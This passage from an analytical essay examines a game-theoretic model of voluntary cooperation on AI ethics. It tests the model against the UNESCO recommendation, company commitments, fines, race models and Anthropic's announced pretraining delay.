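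UNESCO followed some of this advice. According to its *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the public consultation drew more than 50,000 comments. But the text contained 141 measures, according to National Technology News' *UNESCO members adopt ethical AI recommendation*, rather than a short list of modest proposals. If a state had an independent 99% chance of accepting each measure, it would have a 24% chance of accepting them all. UNESCO reports that all 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation in November 2021.

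The unanimous vote shows a problem with treating ratification as cooperation, as LaCroix and Mohseni do. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics*, a working document from the drafting process, explains that states don't ratify recommendations. UNESCO's General Conference adopts them, then invites states to apply them and report on what they have done. If adoption counted as cooperation, every state would have cooperated on the first day, before changing any laws. The choice that requires a sacrifice comes later, when a government decides whether to pay for inspectors or turn down a useful but intrusive system.

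There is little evidence about that later choice. The OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, still describes implementation as voluntary. Member states use UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology to find out where they are unprepared. Completing an assessment takes a government some effort and may lead to better policy, but a count of completed assessments would not show how many states apply the principles, because an assessment only identifies what a state lacks.

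A more recent agreement fits the morals better. In September 2026, ministers from 25 UNESCO countries, including Brazil, Egypt and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on AI in education, according to Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026). They promised to promote and monitor the use of AI in schools while protecting children's interests and teachers' rights. The group is smaller, its members chose to join, and the declaration covers one subject. Much of the harm it addresses is also local, so a country that protects its own pupils benefits even if its neighbours do nothing.

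### Sixteen companies' promises

Companies have made voluntary commitments too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score the publicly disclosed behaviour of 16 companies that had signed up to eight commitments first announced in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

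All 16 companies would count as cooperators if signing were enough, so the scores are good evidence against using signatures to measure compliance. They also show that companies can keep only some of the commitments in a package, which the model's all-or-nothing choice doesn't allow. The low security scores are harder to interpret. Companies may have skipped protecting their weights because it is expensive, as the model would predict. But a company may also protect its weights well and disclose little about how, and the rubric counts only precautions visible to outsiders.

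The study covers a single set of signatories, so it can't be used to test the advice about group size. It also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, since many had commercial reasons to test their products anyway. A proper test would compare several agreements that differ in size and cost, and score the same companies before and after they signed.

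## Adding enforcement and competition to the model

LaCroix and Mohseni stress in their 2021 draft that ethics guidelines lack effective enforcement, but they discuss adding penalties or binding laws only in footnotes. In one footnote they explain that their model has no rewards, because the cost of cooperating can't be negative, and that people drafting an agreement could also punish defectors, as the ACM already does for breaches of its code. They add that the evidence favours rewards over punishments. The two works they cite, DeSombre (2000) and Kaniaru and colleagues (2007), both concern the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. DeSombre describes that experience as "Remarkably Particular" in the title, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

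In another footnote, LaCroix and Mohseni doubt that simply imposing hard law, meaning legally binding regulation, would work either. They had just noted that doctors often fail to follow guidelines they agree with when they have competing incentives. That is a fair warning about rules without penalties, but it doesn't apply to a law with inspectors and fines.

### Cheap and costly promises

If signing a code costs nothing, a lab that intends to ignore it gains as much from signing as one that intends to follow it, so the signature doesn't help anyone tell them apart. LaCroix and Mohseni note that costly signals can promote honesty, and that making a group costly to join can keep free riders out.

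Signing can distinguish honest labs from dishonest ones only if it burdens the dishonest ones more. Suppose a reputation for good conduct is worth 6 units to a lab, and signing means opening its records to auditors. An honest lab loses 2 units of staff time, while a lab that cuts corners loses 10 units when the auditors find out, so only the honest lab gains by signing. A flat fee of 2 units would not separate them, because both would pay it.

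Costly signals also conflict with LaCroix and Mohseni's first moral, to keep the cost of cooperation low. If audits raised the cost of complying from 10% to 12% of the endowment, and labs expected to lose half of it, the cost would rise from 20% to 24% of the perceived loss, closer to the 26% limit for a stable mix in groups of ten.

### The effect of a fine

Suppose that a defector expects to lose a fraction s of its endowment in fines. Cooperation then spreads when

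Γ(x) · rm > c − s

where Γ(x) is the pivotal probability, as before. The fine s is an average, so a penalty of 20% that reaches one defector in four gives s = 0.05. In groups of 20 that need ten cooperators, with c = 0.1 and rm = 0.5, everyone ends up defecting if there is no fine. A modest fine changes that:

| Expected fine (share of endowment) | Tipping point | Stable mix | Groups that reach the threshold at the stable mix |
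|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | – |
| 5% | 35% | 60% | 87% |
| 9% | 25% | 70% | 98% |
| 10% | none | 100% | 100% |

A 5% fine makes a cooperative mix possible but unlikely. Under the draft's settings for imitation and error, the population would spend only about a fifth of its time above the tipping point. A 10% fine cancels the cost of complying, so labs do better by complying at every mix, though the advantage is very small when few labs comply. If 10% of labs comply, it is less than 0.002% of the endowment, and random copying would outweigh it.

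Once the fine exceeds the cost of complying, labs comply even if they think the norm is useless. Enforcement can therefore uphold bad norms as well as good ones. If the true expected loss were 5% of the endowment, a fine of 12% would make every lab spend 10% to prevent it.

Paying cooperators a reward of the same size changes the condition in the same way, so the formulas give no reason to prefer rewards, but the costs differ. With 100 labs that each have 100 units, a 5% reward costs 25 units when five labs comply and 300 when 60 do, while fines apply to fewer labs as compliance spreads. Rewards therefore cost less than fines early on, when few labs comply, but more later.

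### Who detects breaches, and who pays

Fines work only if someone can tell defectors from cooperators. If auditors penalise 25% of defectors but also mistakenly penalise 10% of cooperators, a 20% penalty gives labs an incentive to cooperate worth 3% of the endowment, instead of the 5% it would be worth without those mistakes.

Inspection also has a free-rider problem, since every lab would like the others to fund the inspector. If only signatories pay, a fee of 2% of the endowment adds to the cost of complying and offsets two fifths of a 5% fine. A levy on every lab avoids this, but generally only a government can impose one.

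*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. This could expose a company that broke a promise to slow its research, but not one that shipped a biased product. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, is more pessimistic and lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons AI is harder to govern than nuclear weapons. "Impossible" seems too strong for large computing clusters if companies let auditors in.

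Detection without a penalty may not achieve much either. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing outside monitors of AI companies with bank regulators, because bank regulators are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. If a monitor can only publish findings, s in the formula is just the loss from a bad reputation. LaCroix and Mohseni assume, in the UNESCO example, that this loss is less than the cost of complying.

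Lawsuits are another possible source of s. Unlike a fine for a breach, damages are usually owed only after someone is harmed, and a bankrupt lab can't pay them in full. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability vital but doubts that it is enough on its own.

### Races to be first

In LaCroix and Mohseni's game, a defector saves the cost of complying but doesn't overtake anyone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, instead describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

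Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The first team to finish wins, but its AI may cause a disaster that ruins everyone. Enmity is how much worse a team considers a rival's win than its own. They found that the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity, and more knowledge of one another's capabilities. Their model is the better choice when a single winner could settle the outcome, because the collective-risk game doesn't include a race to finish first.

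Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, combined a race with imitation. In their model, developers must complete W rounds of work to win a large prize. Careful developers pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Reckless ones skip the cost and move at a higher speed v, but face a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their gains. A third type starts carefully and then copies its rival's previous move. Monitors may catch a reckless developer, who then earns nothing for that round.

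When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else, and two simple comparisons give the main result. Two careful developers share the prize after W rounds. Two reckless ones share it after W/v rounds, so they earn v times as much per round, but only if they avoid disaster. Caution is therefore better for both when v(1 − p) is below 1, or

p > 1 − 1/v

Imitation favours caution only under a stricter condition. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless developer gets half against its own kind and the whole prize against a careful rival. If both kinds of rival are equally common, caution wins only when 3v(1 − p) is below 1, or

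p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, these limits are a 33% and a 78% risk of disaster. Between these limits, all developers would be better off being careful, but imitation leads most to be reckless. At a 75% risk, 81% of the population is reckless in the long run. Han and colleagues want rewards or sanctions in this range. Below 33%, they argue, regulation would do harm by preventing a beneficial gain in speed.

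LaCroix and Mohseni's warning about over-regulation depends on whose losses they count. Welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff, and a disaster harms only the developer who cut corners. If a disaster also harmed the public, the range in which speed is worth the risk would shrink and might disappear.

In a long race, the prize matters less than the payoffs from each round, and copying a rival's behaviour keeps recklessness fairly rare even when monitoring is weak. Safety is harder to achieve in larger races because at least one team is more likely to be reckless, and that team wins. LaCroix and Mohseni also prefer small groups, but for a different reason. Han and colleagues' race is the model to use for deciding whether to regulate at all, since the answer depends on how near the prize is.

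LaCroix and Mohseni wrote in their January 2021 draft that the framework had "yet to be applied" to cooperation on AI safety and ethics. If they meant evolutionary game theory, Han and colleagues had already applied it in their manuscript dated 26 July 2019. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only the collective-risk game with a threshold.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues later added promises to the race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Developers choose whether to enter an agreement to act safely, and only those who enter it and then break it face a sanction. This works better than punishing all risky development, because developers remain free to take risks that are worth taking. In LaCroix and Mohseni's UNESCO example, by contrast, signatories can break their promise with little consequence. The 2022 model is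 a good starting point for a drafter who can find someone to impose the sanction.

The enforcer in that model is reliable. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) instead treat regulators as players who may neglect their work, alongside developers who may build unsafe systems and users who decide whether to trust them. They had language models play these roles and found them less trusting and less cooperative than standard game theory predicts. Rewarding regulators for effective work helped when users trusted fully. The results varied with the language model used, but the set-up suits a policymaker who doubts regulators more than developers.

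### When cost and risk change

Every calculation so far has held the cost and the perceived loss fixed. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lets both vary. It uses Santos and Pacheco's players and payoffs, but the risk and the cost of cooperating both rise with defection and fall with cooperation. A higher risk also raises the cost.

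Universal defection, with risk and cost at their maximum, is always stable in this model. Mixes of cooperators and defectors can also be stable, sometimes two at once. In one example, groups of eight need five cooperators, each player starts with 2 units, and the cost can range from 0.1 to 0.3. Depending on where it starts, the population can end up with no cooperators, about 77% cooperating at the high cost, or about 86% cooperating at the low cost.

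Wang and colleagues conclude that a temporary subsidy could have a lasting effect by moving a population out of a bad state. With fixed costs, this also works for groups of five, because they have a stable mix to settle into. It does not work for the groups of 20 above, which would return to defection as soon as the fine ended. Falling costs might change that, for instance if auditors became cheaper as more labs hired them. The model is useful for deciding how long support must last, but it leaves out random error and assumes that all feedbacks are linear, so the percentages are only illustrations.

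### The paper's place in the literature

De Neufville and Baum's *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (2021), a review of research on cooperation in AI, groups solutions to collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by a community. LaCroix and Mohseni's paper belongs with self-organisation, since the labs in its model have no regulator and their customers don't reward good conduct. Adding a fine moves the model towards regulation.

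Later modellers seem to have made little use of the paper. Wang and colleagues cite Santos and Pacheco but not LaCroix and Mohseni among their 51 references, and they take their examples from climate and vaccination. Han co-authored both later AI models described above, and neither uses the collective-risk threshold.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay, and the company might extend it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining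 to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

The models would measure this step in different ways:

| Model | Cost to Anthropic | What would count as an effect |
|---|---|---|
| LaCroix and Mohseni | The share of its endowment it gives up | Its group reaches a threshold it would have missed |
| Han and colleagues | A lower chance of winning the race | A lower risk of disaster, or rivals who become careful too |
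| Wang and colleagues | A sum that falls if others follow | Enough companies follow to pass the tipping point |
| The game with a fine | The sacrifice, minus any penalty avoided | None on rivals, unless they face a penalty too |

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead. In LaCroix and Mohseni's game, the delay achieves nothing if, say, three companies have to slow down and only one does. But a theft of the weights would hurt Anthropic directly, so for that part of the risk the company is close to being a group of one and has a reason to secure them whatever its rivals do.

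Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The estimate covers only timing, but Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and a three-day delay could come with a large improvement in both or none.

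A race model adds the danger that a less careful rival wins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates why stopping unilaterally might be a mistake, using an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic wins and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of winning, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a delay cut Anthropic's chance of winning to 40%, the delay would have to raise the chance of a good outcome after an Anthropic win from 80% to 85% to keep the overall chance at 70%.

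In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects rivals to respond and describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt a safety practice after losing job candidates to Anthropic because of it. This resembles the imitation in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, with success in recruitment as the payoff that others notice. Mowshowitz objects that a company leading the field also induces its rivals to race faster, so they can copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

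Rivals may also doubt that Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be moving on to the next stage as planned. Outsiders can't tell a scheduled gap from a real sacrifice, so the announcement alone is weak evidence of a sacrifice. The verified disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose could help rivals tell which it was if they showed how Anthropic used its computing power before and after November, and if auditors could compare that use with its earlier plans.
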